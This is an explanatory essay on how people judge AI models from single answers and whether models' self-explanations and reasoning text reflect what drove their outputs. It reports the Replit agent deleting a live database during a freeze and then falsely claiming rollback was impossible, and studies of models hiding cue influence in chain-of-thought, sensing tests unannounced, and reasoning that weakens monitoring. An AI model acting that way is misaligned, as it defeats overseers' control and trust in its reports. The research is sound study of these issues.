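Suppose a user thinks she is equally likely to be dealing with either of the two people. If the person fails an easy problem, it is probably the weak one, who fails easy problems ten times as often, so she should expect that person to solve only 19% of hard problems. If she is using one of the two systems and it fails an easy problem, she should still expect it to solve 75% of hard problems. If she treats the system like a person, she will reject many right answers.

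A user who predicts a model's abilities as she would a person's would rely on it too much after seeing it solve a hard problem. People who have solved a hard problem will solve an easy one 97% of the time, but the models do so only 81% of the time. The same habit would lead her to rely on a model too little after seeing it fail at an easy problem.

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for a similar mismatch in seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They also misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 28% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme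 clearly and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

By the researchers' definition, a person who passes such a test can use the concept. This overestimates people, many of whom could define a Shakespearean sonnet but not write one.

### What people expect after seeing one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people's belief that a model will answer one question correctly depends on its answer to another. They call this relationship the human generalisation function. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

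For most pairs of questions picked at random, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate of how it would do on the other, so the researchers searched for pairs that would. They also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their minds. According to its predictions, a wrong answer changes people's expectations 46% of the time and a right answer 32% of the time. For example, just as we would with a person, people hardly change their expectations on a hard chemistry question after a right answer to a basic question about colour, but they are more likely to change them after a wrong one.

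Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted expectations with the real answers of eight models. Expectations matched GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1, for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong. But they matched GPT-4 worst for a user who needs to be 99% sure, with a score of 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are in answers that turn out to be wrong. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

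The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is only 0.013, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with BERT's predictions used in place of people's. Participants also didn't know which model they were judging, whereas most users know whether they are paying for the best one. The low scores of all eight models are more informative, because they suggest that one answer is a poor guide to the next. Llama 2, for instance, worked out one player's position after a series of swaps in an imaginary football match, but got another player's position wrong in an almost identical puzzle.

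Vafa and colleagues also show how a more capable model can get a smaller share of a user's questions right. One hypothetical model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits asks it ten arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. She trusts the second with all mathematics, asks it ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, and gets 20 right answers out of 30. The second model gives her more right answers, but also ten wrong ones that she had no reason to suspect.

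### Hard for people, hard for the machine?

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied one part of this reasoning, which they call human projection. In their theory, a user's estimate of a problem's difficulty for an AI is λ × (its difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (its real difficulty for the AI), where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, the user's estimate is accurate, and if λ is 1, she assumes that the problem is as hard for the AI as it is for people.

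They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023, ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and did about equally well on problems people found easy and hard. They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance, and another 222 to predict that of a randomly chosen person.

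On average, people expected ChatGPT to get 80% right, which was almost exactly correct. Their expectations ranged from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. For every ten percentage points that a problem was harder for humans, participants lowered their expectations by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 7 for a person. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people lowered their expectations at almost the same rate as those judging ChatGPT. So people may simply think of ChatGPT as someone who is good at maths, and the smaller drop doesn't have to mean that they projected less onto it.

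Participants then saw the result of one problem and revised their prediction for another. Successes on hard problems distorted their expectations more than failures on easy ones did. The results imply that a success on a hard problem raised confidence in ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, while a failure on an easy problem lowered it by only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

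In a further experiment, 117 people each made 60 choices between handing a problem to a person or to an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while the person succeeded 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems. Of the participants who saw a named AI that seemed to type its answers, 34% ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% of those who saw a plain "black box".

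The theory predicts that people who project will use the AI for everything or for nothing, because they assume that success at one kind of problem means general ability. But 55% of those who saw the human-like AI found the best policy, as did 73% of those who saw the black box. With enough feedback, most people can learn that a machine's strengths differ from their own. Chatbot users rarely get feedback that promptly, and their problems rarely come labelled as easy or hard.

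### One error read as incompetence

Research on under-reliance began with programs simpler than language models. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast how well business students would do on their course, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. The model forecast more accurately in all five studies. In the business-school task, the human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's.

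Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a forecasting model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, which they call algorithm aversion. This held even for participants who had seen both the model's forecasts and a human's, although 83% of them had seen the model do better. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own errors didn't reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

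Logg (2019) notes that people cite this finding as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, when it concerns what they do after seeing one err. Most participants had watched the model make 10 or 15 forecasts, so they weren't giving up on it after a single mistake. They may also have expected near-perfect forecasts at first, which would make some loss of confidence reasonable, though they were still wrong to choose a worse forecaster instead.

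People's trust in a chatbot also depends on the kind of error it makes. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real failures by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or might discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Trust fell 75% more among parents who saw the second kind of error. Of these parents, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Few people in either group went on to use Dewey (1.3% and 3.3%, or about 6 and 15 people).

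Dewey's answers are mostly accurate, so parents who turned away from it probably lost a useful source. But they had seen only its failures and couldn't know how rare these were. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation: Not all misses are alike* (2025) reports a similar pattern. People's ratings of an AI depended on how easy its mistakes were to avoid, as well as on how many it made.

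A newer experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found less sign of this in what people would pay to use an AI tool. In it, 577 US adults saw the tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five staged errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

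This doesn't contradict Dreyfuss and Raux. A fall of five percentage points in the expected chance of success lowers the value of a 50-cent reward by only 2.5 cents, and Anthis and colleagues designed their experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more. Five such errors also lowered the bids of people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, which fits Rapp and colleagues' finding that strange replies unsettle novices the most.

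The bids also suggest that people relied too little on the best tool. If it had kept succeeding 90% of the time, each chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents, but people bid 27. At a 50% success rate, it would have been worth 25 cents, and they bid 21. Some of this caution was sensible, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have expected to do worse than in the demonstration.

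Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how well someone shows that ability on a particular occasion. Taking one failure as proof of incompetence confuses the two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test because she misunderstands the question. As Grzankowski and colleagues argue, a model's trouble counting the letters in "strawberry" is likewise weak evidence about its reasoning. A user can separate competence from performance by rewording the question and seeing whether the error persists.

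### From one task or system to the next

Users also carry expectations between quite different tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI, whose accuracy varied by task, to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. For every ten points higher that people rated its accuracy at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was three to four points higher. Within a task, they changed their estimates about half as much as the evidence warranted, so if the results justified a rise from 60% to 80%, they would move to about 70%. Whether they accepted the AI's output depended more on these estimates than on confidence in their own ability.

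A system that is good at one task may well be good at another, so users with no other information should give some weight to its performance on the first when predicting the second. Biswas and colleagues therefore seem too strict when they say that rational users would start afresh with each task. The mistake is to keep generalizing in this way once the evidence points the other way. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people did this, expecting an AI's different abilities to go together even after seeing that they didn't.

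People may also carry beliefs from one AI system to another. Psychologists use the term "theory of machine" for people's beliefs about how algorithms work and how algorithmic judgement differs from human judgement. Rebholz (2026), in *Lay Theories About Artificial Versus Artificial Intelligence*, argues that research should also cover how people tell algorithms apart, since they use many in daily life. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes this as "Theory of Machine 2.0". This proposal for research doesn't measure how far beliefs about one chatbot carry over to another.

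Biswas and colleagues cite two studies of how people generalise from one AI system to others. Richardson and colleagues found that after one algorithm performed badly, people were less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Manoli and colleagues found that harmful behaviour by one AI made people distrust AI systems in general. People generalised less when a human had behaved in the same way. Someone who gave up on a weak chatbot years ago may therefore be slow to try a much better one. Companies also replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name, so even a user's experience of that same product can be out of date.

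### Does the inference improve with better models?

Vafa and colleagues, and Dreyfuss and Raux, tested models that are now old. The 2026 experiments used staged errors or simulated systems, so they show how people react to errors but not how well people predict the models they use today.

People's sense of difficulty would be a better guide to a model's abilities if the same tasks were hard for both. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) provides some evidence of this for everyday reasoning. People answered 71% of its questions correctly, and models tended to fail the same questions that people did. Small changes of wording caused errors in both. But Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe leading models as "jagged", meaning they match experts on many hard tasks while failing some that most people find simple.

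Improving a model doesn't necessarily remove this unevenness. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, represents a model's knowledge as points scattered along a line, with errors more likely in the gaps between them. Suppose there are two gaps, of lengths 1 and 9, which average 5. A question that lands at random falls in the longer gap nine times out of ten, so the gap around a question averages 8.2. Users therefore encounter more errors than the average gap length suggests. Doubling the number of points would halve both gaps and make errors rarer, but one gap would still be nine times as long as the other. This is a mathematical model rather than a measurement, but it explains how average quality can rise while users still can't tell where the errors are.

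Suppose instead that models became uniformly good, so that the two systems in the earlier table solved 99% and 97% of problems, easy or hard. After a success on a hard problem, a user who thinks of the system as a person would expect it to solve 97% of easy ones, which would now be close to the true figure of 98%. But after a failure on an easy problem, she would still expect it to solve only 19% of hard ones, when the true figure would be 97.5%. As models improve, trusting them after a success becomes safer, but users who give up on them after a failure on an easy problem miss out on more correct answers.

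## Is the reason a model gives the reason it acted on?

When a model makes a mistake, users often ask it what went wrong. The answer may determine whether they change their instructions, forgive the model or stop using it. In the summer of 2025, two such answers made the news.

### A deleted database and a suspended account

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's AI agent, which writes software and runs commands for users. The project was under a freeze, so the agent should have changed nothing, but according to Fortune (2025) it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its database queries came back empty.

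According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent also told him that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked. The Stack notes that Lemkin seemed to believe the agent, although Replit's guide said that rollbacks cover database changes. The guide was describing the development environment, though, and the agent had deleted data in live use, so reading the guide might not have told him whether a rollback would work.

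Fortune reported that the agent "admitted" to panicking, which treats its account as testimony. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged what the agent told him had he known what he knew now. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a separation between development and live databases, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures would help regardless of why the agent deleted the data.

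Some parts of the agent's account are easier to check than others. A record of the session would show which commands it ran and which queries came back empty. It is harder to establish whether the empty results led to the deletion, but Replit could have tested this by repeating the session many times with queries that returned data. The claim of panic is even harder to check, because it isn't clear what would count as panic in a language model. But panic is a familiar human excuse, and it makes the deletion seem less deliberate because, in Malle's terms, it is a cause rather than a reason.

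Lemkin's questions may also have shaped the answers. The software blogger Goedecke writes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin was harsh enough to ask the agent for a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team. Chatbots can apologise for things they never did. The blog AI Weirdness describes an apology from ChatGPT, which the blogger had blamed for recommending a giraffe as chief executive of a startup in a conversation that never took place.

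The other incident involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 11 August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended Grok's account. *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports that Grok, once reinstated, told users it had been suspended for accusing Israel and the US of genocide in Gaza. BOOM found that Grok attributed the suspension to its posts about homicide rates by race when answering in French, and suggested bugs or mass reports from users when answering in Portuguese. Gizmodo counted at least three contradictory answers. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the cause.

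X decided on the suspension, so even a perfect view of Grok's own workings wouldn't have revealed the reason. Grok's answers could only be guesses based on whatever text it had. But each one sounded informed, and a user who saw only one had no sign that there were others. Regenerating the reply, as Shanahan and colleagues suggest, would probably have exposed the guesswork.

### What a listener takes from a stated reason

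People learn more from a reason than it states. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) use Malle's work to describe what people learn when the reason concerns an AI system. In their example, a self-driving car crashes because debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. Someone who accepts this explanation learns that the car represented the road as having a limit of 50 km/h, that the debris caused this, and that with a clean camera the car would have driven at 20 km/h. From this they can derive a rule for other cases, such as that the car is unsafe near any road sign while its camera is dirty.

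Explanations that a model writes in ordinary language often give only its representation of the input. Suppose a program classifies a cat in a photograph as a carnivore and gives the explanation "Because it has whiskers." This leaves out what in the photograph made the program detect whiskers and what would have changed its answer. Most people would assume that it detected the cat's whiskers. If it was responding to blades of grass instead, it may also classify a tortoise in long grass as a carnivore, which would surprise anyone who had accepted the explanation.

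Listeners can similarly read more into the Replit agent's account that it panicked because its queries came back empty. They may infer that it would have left the database alone if the queries had returned data, and that avoiding empty results will prevent another deletion. If the agent would have deleted the database anyway, this precaution doesn't address the cause.

Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if further cases don't contradict the understanding of the system it gives the listener. Faithfulness helps an explanation succeed, but they don't require it. This standard suits ordinary users, who can't look inside a model. But a user who asks a chatbot only once whether to rent or buy never sees a further case, so a false explanation can meet the standard because nobody tested it. Jacovi and colleagues accept that someone has to decide how much testing is enough, and leave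 that decision to society and regulators.

### Planting a cue

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes in detail the most common test of whether a model's explanation is faithful. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, and it chooses, say, B. They then ask again but add a cue that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D." If the model now chooses D, the cue very probably changed its answer. The explanation counts as faithful if it mentions the cue's influence, and as unfaithful if it cites only facts about the subject.

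The test includes only questions on which the model switched to the suggested answer. If a cue changes 30 answers out of 100, and the explanation mentions the cue in 12 of those 30 cases, the faithfulness rate is 40%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), their cues included patterns in the position of the correct answers and suggestions from supposed experts. These cues regularly changed models' answers without appearing in the explanations. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of cue on two newer models trained to reason at length before answering. When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so users shouldn't take detail as a sign of candour.

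Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights (the internal numbers set by training). Each model answered 498 questions once without a cue and once with each of six cues. The cues changed about 29% of the answers given with one (10,276 of 35,856). The share of these changed answers in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The low rates of 2025 are therefore not typical of all reasoning models. The rate also varied with the kind of cue, and was only 35.5% for cues that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for those that invited the model to agree with someone.

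Where a model mentions the cue matters to users, who may see only the final answer. By a count of keywords, the reasoning text acknowledged the cue in about 87.5% of cases and the answer in about 28.6%. Young suggests that the models recognise the cue's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of what the reasoning contains. In either case, someone who read only the answers would usually have missed what changed them. (Readers may also miss a cue that the reasoning text does mention.)

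These percentages depend on who or what judges whether an explanation "mentions" a cue. Young compared three automated methods on the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On cues that invited agreement, two of the methods gave the same verdict hardly more often than chance would predict. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though a gap of 50 points is unlikely to come from the scoring alone.

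Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. It acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models do the same, users may often think a model worked out an answer that it took from a hint in the prompt, and then expect it to answer similar questions without a hint.

### Unfaithful, or only incomplete?

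Zaman and Srivastava think researchers have read too much into these results. A model's computation is spread over billions of numbers, and no short text can include everything that affected the answer. If a friend says she is renting because she may move, and doesn't mention that she also dislikes gardening, her explanation is incomplete but not false.

They first ran the cue test on three small models and found at least 80% of explanations unfaithful, as earlier researchers had. They then ran two other tests on the explanations that had failed. In one, they replaced the whole explanation with three dots and checked whether the model's answer changed. If it did, the explanation must have contributed to the answer. More than 20% of the explanations passed in many settings, and the highest rate was 60%. In the other test, they made the model unlearn single steps of its reasoning and checked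 whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the explanations they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

An explanation can pass these tests and still fail the cue test. The professor's opinion may bias the reasoning towards D, and that reasoning may then lead the model to answer D. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that explanations can carry part of a cue's effect in this way without ever mentioning the cue. The cue might produce one plainly illogical step, or it might slightly bias many steps that each look reasonable. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how to find where the bias occurs and tell these cases apart by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and seeing how its final answers change.

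But an omission can harm a user as much as a false statement can. Even if every step in the explanation mattered, the user would not know that the model would have answered B if nobody had mentioned the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that if a model leaves out the cue only for brevity, at least some of its explanations should mention it when the model writes many. They therefore estimated the chance that at least one of several explanations would mention the cue. With 16 explanations and the professor cue, this chance was close to 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two models. Extra explanations hardly raised the chance when the cue was in the prompt's metadata or was a pattern of black squares.

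This standard is lenient. If each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of 16 did. Most users read only one explanation, which would then usually leave the professor out.

### Explaining first changes the choice

An explanation that follows a recommendation can't have influenced it. A user might therefore ask for the reasons before the recommendation, hoping to see what the recommendation is based on. In a survey experiment on housing, asking for the reasons first changed many of the choices.

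In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models answer as imagined Americans, such as a Republican with a mortgage or a Democrat who rents. The models chose whether to support affordable housing an eighth of a mile from that person's home, and two miles from it. Three of the models answered in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by the choice. The table shows how often the choices in the two explanation formats differed from the matching choices given alone, out of 360 comparisons each.

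| Model | Explanation after the choice | Explanation before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The middle column serves as a baseline because, in that format, the model chose before it explained. Any differences there must come from the wording of the request or from chance in picking words. With this baseline subtracted, explaining first changed about 17% of Qwen's choices, 9% of Phi-4's and 34% of Gemma's. Qwen's and Gemma's choices became less supportive of the housing on average. Phi-4's average barely changed because its choices moved in both directions about equally.

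The content of the explanations changed too. All three models mentioned distance more often when they explained first, by 14 to 34 percentage points. Writing about how close the housing would be may have led them to give distance more weight, although Cai and colleagues didn't test this.

Reasons a model gives before it chooses may describe that choice fairly well, because the model produces the choice from text that includes them. They are a poor guide to what the model would have chosen if nobody had asked for reasons. A user who wants to know why the chatbot recommended renting yesterday can't find out by asking it to reason step by step today, because it may be making a different decision. The three models in this experiment are small, and larger ones may change their choices less when asked for reasons.

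### Sums and stockings

A model can describe a method it didn't use even when nobody has planted a cue. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the total. Another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, in which they add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

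The school method justifies the answer, but it is not how the model reached it. This is probably because the model learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, but developed its own way of adding because that helped it predict the right digits. The training text did not describe the model's method.

People also give wrong reasons for their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it might have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour much as an observer would, by picking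 a cause that seems plausible.

The shoppers resemble a chatbot that recommends renting more often when "rent" comes first in the question, but always gives the user's possible move as its reason. So an unfaithful self-explanation doesn't prove that a model has no reasons, just as it doesn't prove that shoppers have none.

But the comparison doesn't make a model's account as trustworthy as a person's. The shoppers were explaining a trivial choice between identical things, whereas a woman who leaves work early to collect her sick son usually knows why she left. People also have long experience of how others misreport their motives, and can allow for vanity or embarrassment. Models' errors are less familiar, since hardly anyone would add two numbers by estimating the total and then sincerely report having carried the 1.

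### Can a model report on its own workings?

When a model explains an earlier reply, it can draw on both the words in the conversation and its activations, the internal numbers it computed while processing those words. It could therefore in principle report something about how it reached its answer, and researchers have begun to test whether models do.

A test of whether a model can report its own internal states has to rule out guessing from the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey found the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation that contained no clues to the concept. Lindsey then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test,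 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also added the matching concept to the model's earlier activations, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer seems to have depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text, but the model also gave a confident but false account of an intention.

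A success rate of 20% on an artificial task gives users little reason to believe what a chatbot tells them about itself, but it is some evidence that models can sometimes do more than guess about their own workings.

Other researchers test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's other answers, regardless of how the model produced the explanation. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, found that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led to wrong predictions, and that more convincing explanations did not lead to more accurate ones.

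Results for newer models are more encouraging. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, using other language models in place of human readers. Seeing a model's self-explanation closed 11–37% of the gap between the readers' usual accuracy and perfect prediction. Self-explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, as we would expect if models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. However, 5–15% of the self-explanations were badly misleading, and a user can't tell which ones from the wording.

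These findings are compatible with the results of the cue tests. If a chatbot says it recommended renting because of a possible move, the explanation may help the user predict what the chatbot will tell her sister, even if it omits the effect of the order of the options. Cue tests are designed to find influences that a model is likely to omit, while prediction tests also count the ordinary influences that it reports correctly.

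### Reading the activations

Instead of asking the model, researchers can try to read its activations, which are long lists of numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to activity in the human brain, which is also hard to interpret directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a way to translate activations into text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of the model to describe a list of activations in words, and a second copy to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must contain.

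The researchers used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested, although it hadn't written so. Other methods supported these findings. A self-explanation would have been little use here, because the researchers were looking for something the model had left out of its text.

The descriptions also need checking, because training rewards the two copies for rebuilding the activations and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are faithful or even readable. A plausible description could contain enough information to rebuild the activations and still include a false sentence.

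Developers have growing reason to want such tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model does more of its work without writing it down, readers can learn less from its text, even if everything in the text is true.

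Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its product monitors on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The tools also require access to a model's activations, which people using a commercial chatbot don't have.

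## Can readers see in a model's reasoning text what led to the answer?

Users of commercial chatbots can't inspect a model's activations, but many can open a panel and read some version of its reasoning text. This text looks like better evidence than a self-explanation given after the answer, because it comes before the answer. If the chatbot writes "She may move within two years, so the fees matter" and then recommends renting, the user will naturally assume that the possible move led to the advice. To check whether it did, researchers need a way to find out which sentences the model actually used.

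### Deleting one sentence at a time

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted sentences from a model's reasoning to find which earlier sentences a later one depends on. They define a later sentence as dependent on an earlier one if deleting only the earlier one changes the meaning of what the model writes next. Suppose the model has written sentences 1 to 9 and then writes sentence 10. The researchers remove sentence 4, let the model continue from the remaining eight, and compare the new sentence with sentence 10. They never remove sentence 9, because the model would write it again.

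They also made the model always choose its most probable next token, so that chance couldn't alter the result. A second language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

In one of their problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find how far he runs in a week. Its reasoning text reaches the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Four of the earlier sentences are candidates for what that sentence depended on:

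- **A:** an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- **B:** a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D:** "First, let's understand the components here."

The right answer is C. Without C, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". B is tempting because it contains the length of a sprint, but the model can still get that number from the question.

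Levy and colleagues gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions like this one and, as a hint, showed them how the new sentence would begin. The questions came from 30 reasoning texts in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved 15 school maths problems. On average, participants got 29% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best score was 48%. People with a background in science or technology, frequent users of AI and people already familiar with reasoning text did no better than the rest. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

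Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's. With 80 people answering, 20.9% is too far below the 25% expected from guessing to be chance, so participants must have had ideas in common about Qwen's texts that led them to the wrong sentences. Their ideas helped somewhat on DeepSeek's texts. But each model supplied only about 25 questions, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the gap.

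Agreement among participants was also a poor guide to the right sentence. On 25 questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, and they were right on 10 of these (40%). Random guessing would get at least 10 right about 7% of the time.

### What the deletions measure

The table shows three questions on which at least half of the participants agreed on a wrong answer.

| Problem | What the model wrote | Most common choice | Sentence that mattered | What the model wrote without it |
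|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep in three cities | Charleston has 4 times Seattle's 20 sheep | "Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle" | "Seattle has 20 sheep." | A remark about finding Charleston's number first |
| Discounted glasses | "Wait, is that right?" | A discounted glass costs $3 | "Okay, let's see." | "Therefore, the total cost should be..." |
| Interrupted download | A question about whether the restart wipes out all progress | The restart comes 40% of the way through | "First, let me break down the problem into parts." | "Let me break it down step by step." |

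In the sheep problem, the participants chose a fact that the model clearly needed. But deleting one copy changed nothing, because the fact also appears just before the target sentence and in the question. The deletion test can therefore miss information that a model uses if it occurs more than once.

The test can also indicate a dependence where there is hardly any. In the download problem, when a sentence about breaking the problem down was removed, the model wrote another one like it. It may then have turned to the restart, exactly as before, but the test covers only the first new sentence. The sprints example may be similar, since "So first, maybe I should find" also sounds like the start of a plan.

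Because the model always chooses the most probable token, the test can also treat a small change in probability like a large one. If one continuation has a probability of 51% and another 49%, a trivial deletion could reverse their order and produce a completely different sentence. The test would count this the same as a deletion that made a near-certain sentence almost impossible.

The biggest limitation is that a sentence can change the next sentence without changing the answer. In the glasses problem, the model had already reached the right total of $64. The words "Okay, let's see" affected whether it stopped to check, but probably not its answer. The models solved all 15 problems correctly, and problems this easy leave a lot of freedom in how to word the solution. A reader who followed the arithmetic perfectly could still fail to guess the next remark.

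### Sentences that change the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence in a model's reasoning affected its final answer. They used ten maths problems that a smaller DeepSeek model solved 25–75% of the time. They restarted the model 100 times from each sentence and compared its final answers when it kept the sentence with its answers when it wrote something different there. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps changed the answers more than calculations and recalled facts did.

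One of their problems, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why this makes sense. The model first heads toward 20, because the number has five digits and each takes up to four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. Once the model has decided to multiply five by four, it gets 20 almost automatically, but a decision to check the answer by another method can still correct it. So "let me break this down" may deserve more attention than most readers would give it, at least on hard problems.

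Bogdan and colleagues also measured how pairs of sentences were connected by making the model ignore one sentence and recording how the probabilities of words in later sentences changed. The results correlated only weakly with those from restarting the model (0.20 on average), so readers who do badly by one measure of dependence might do better by another.

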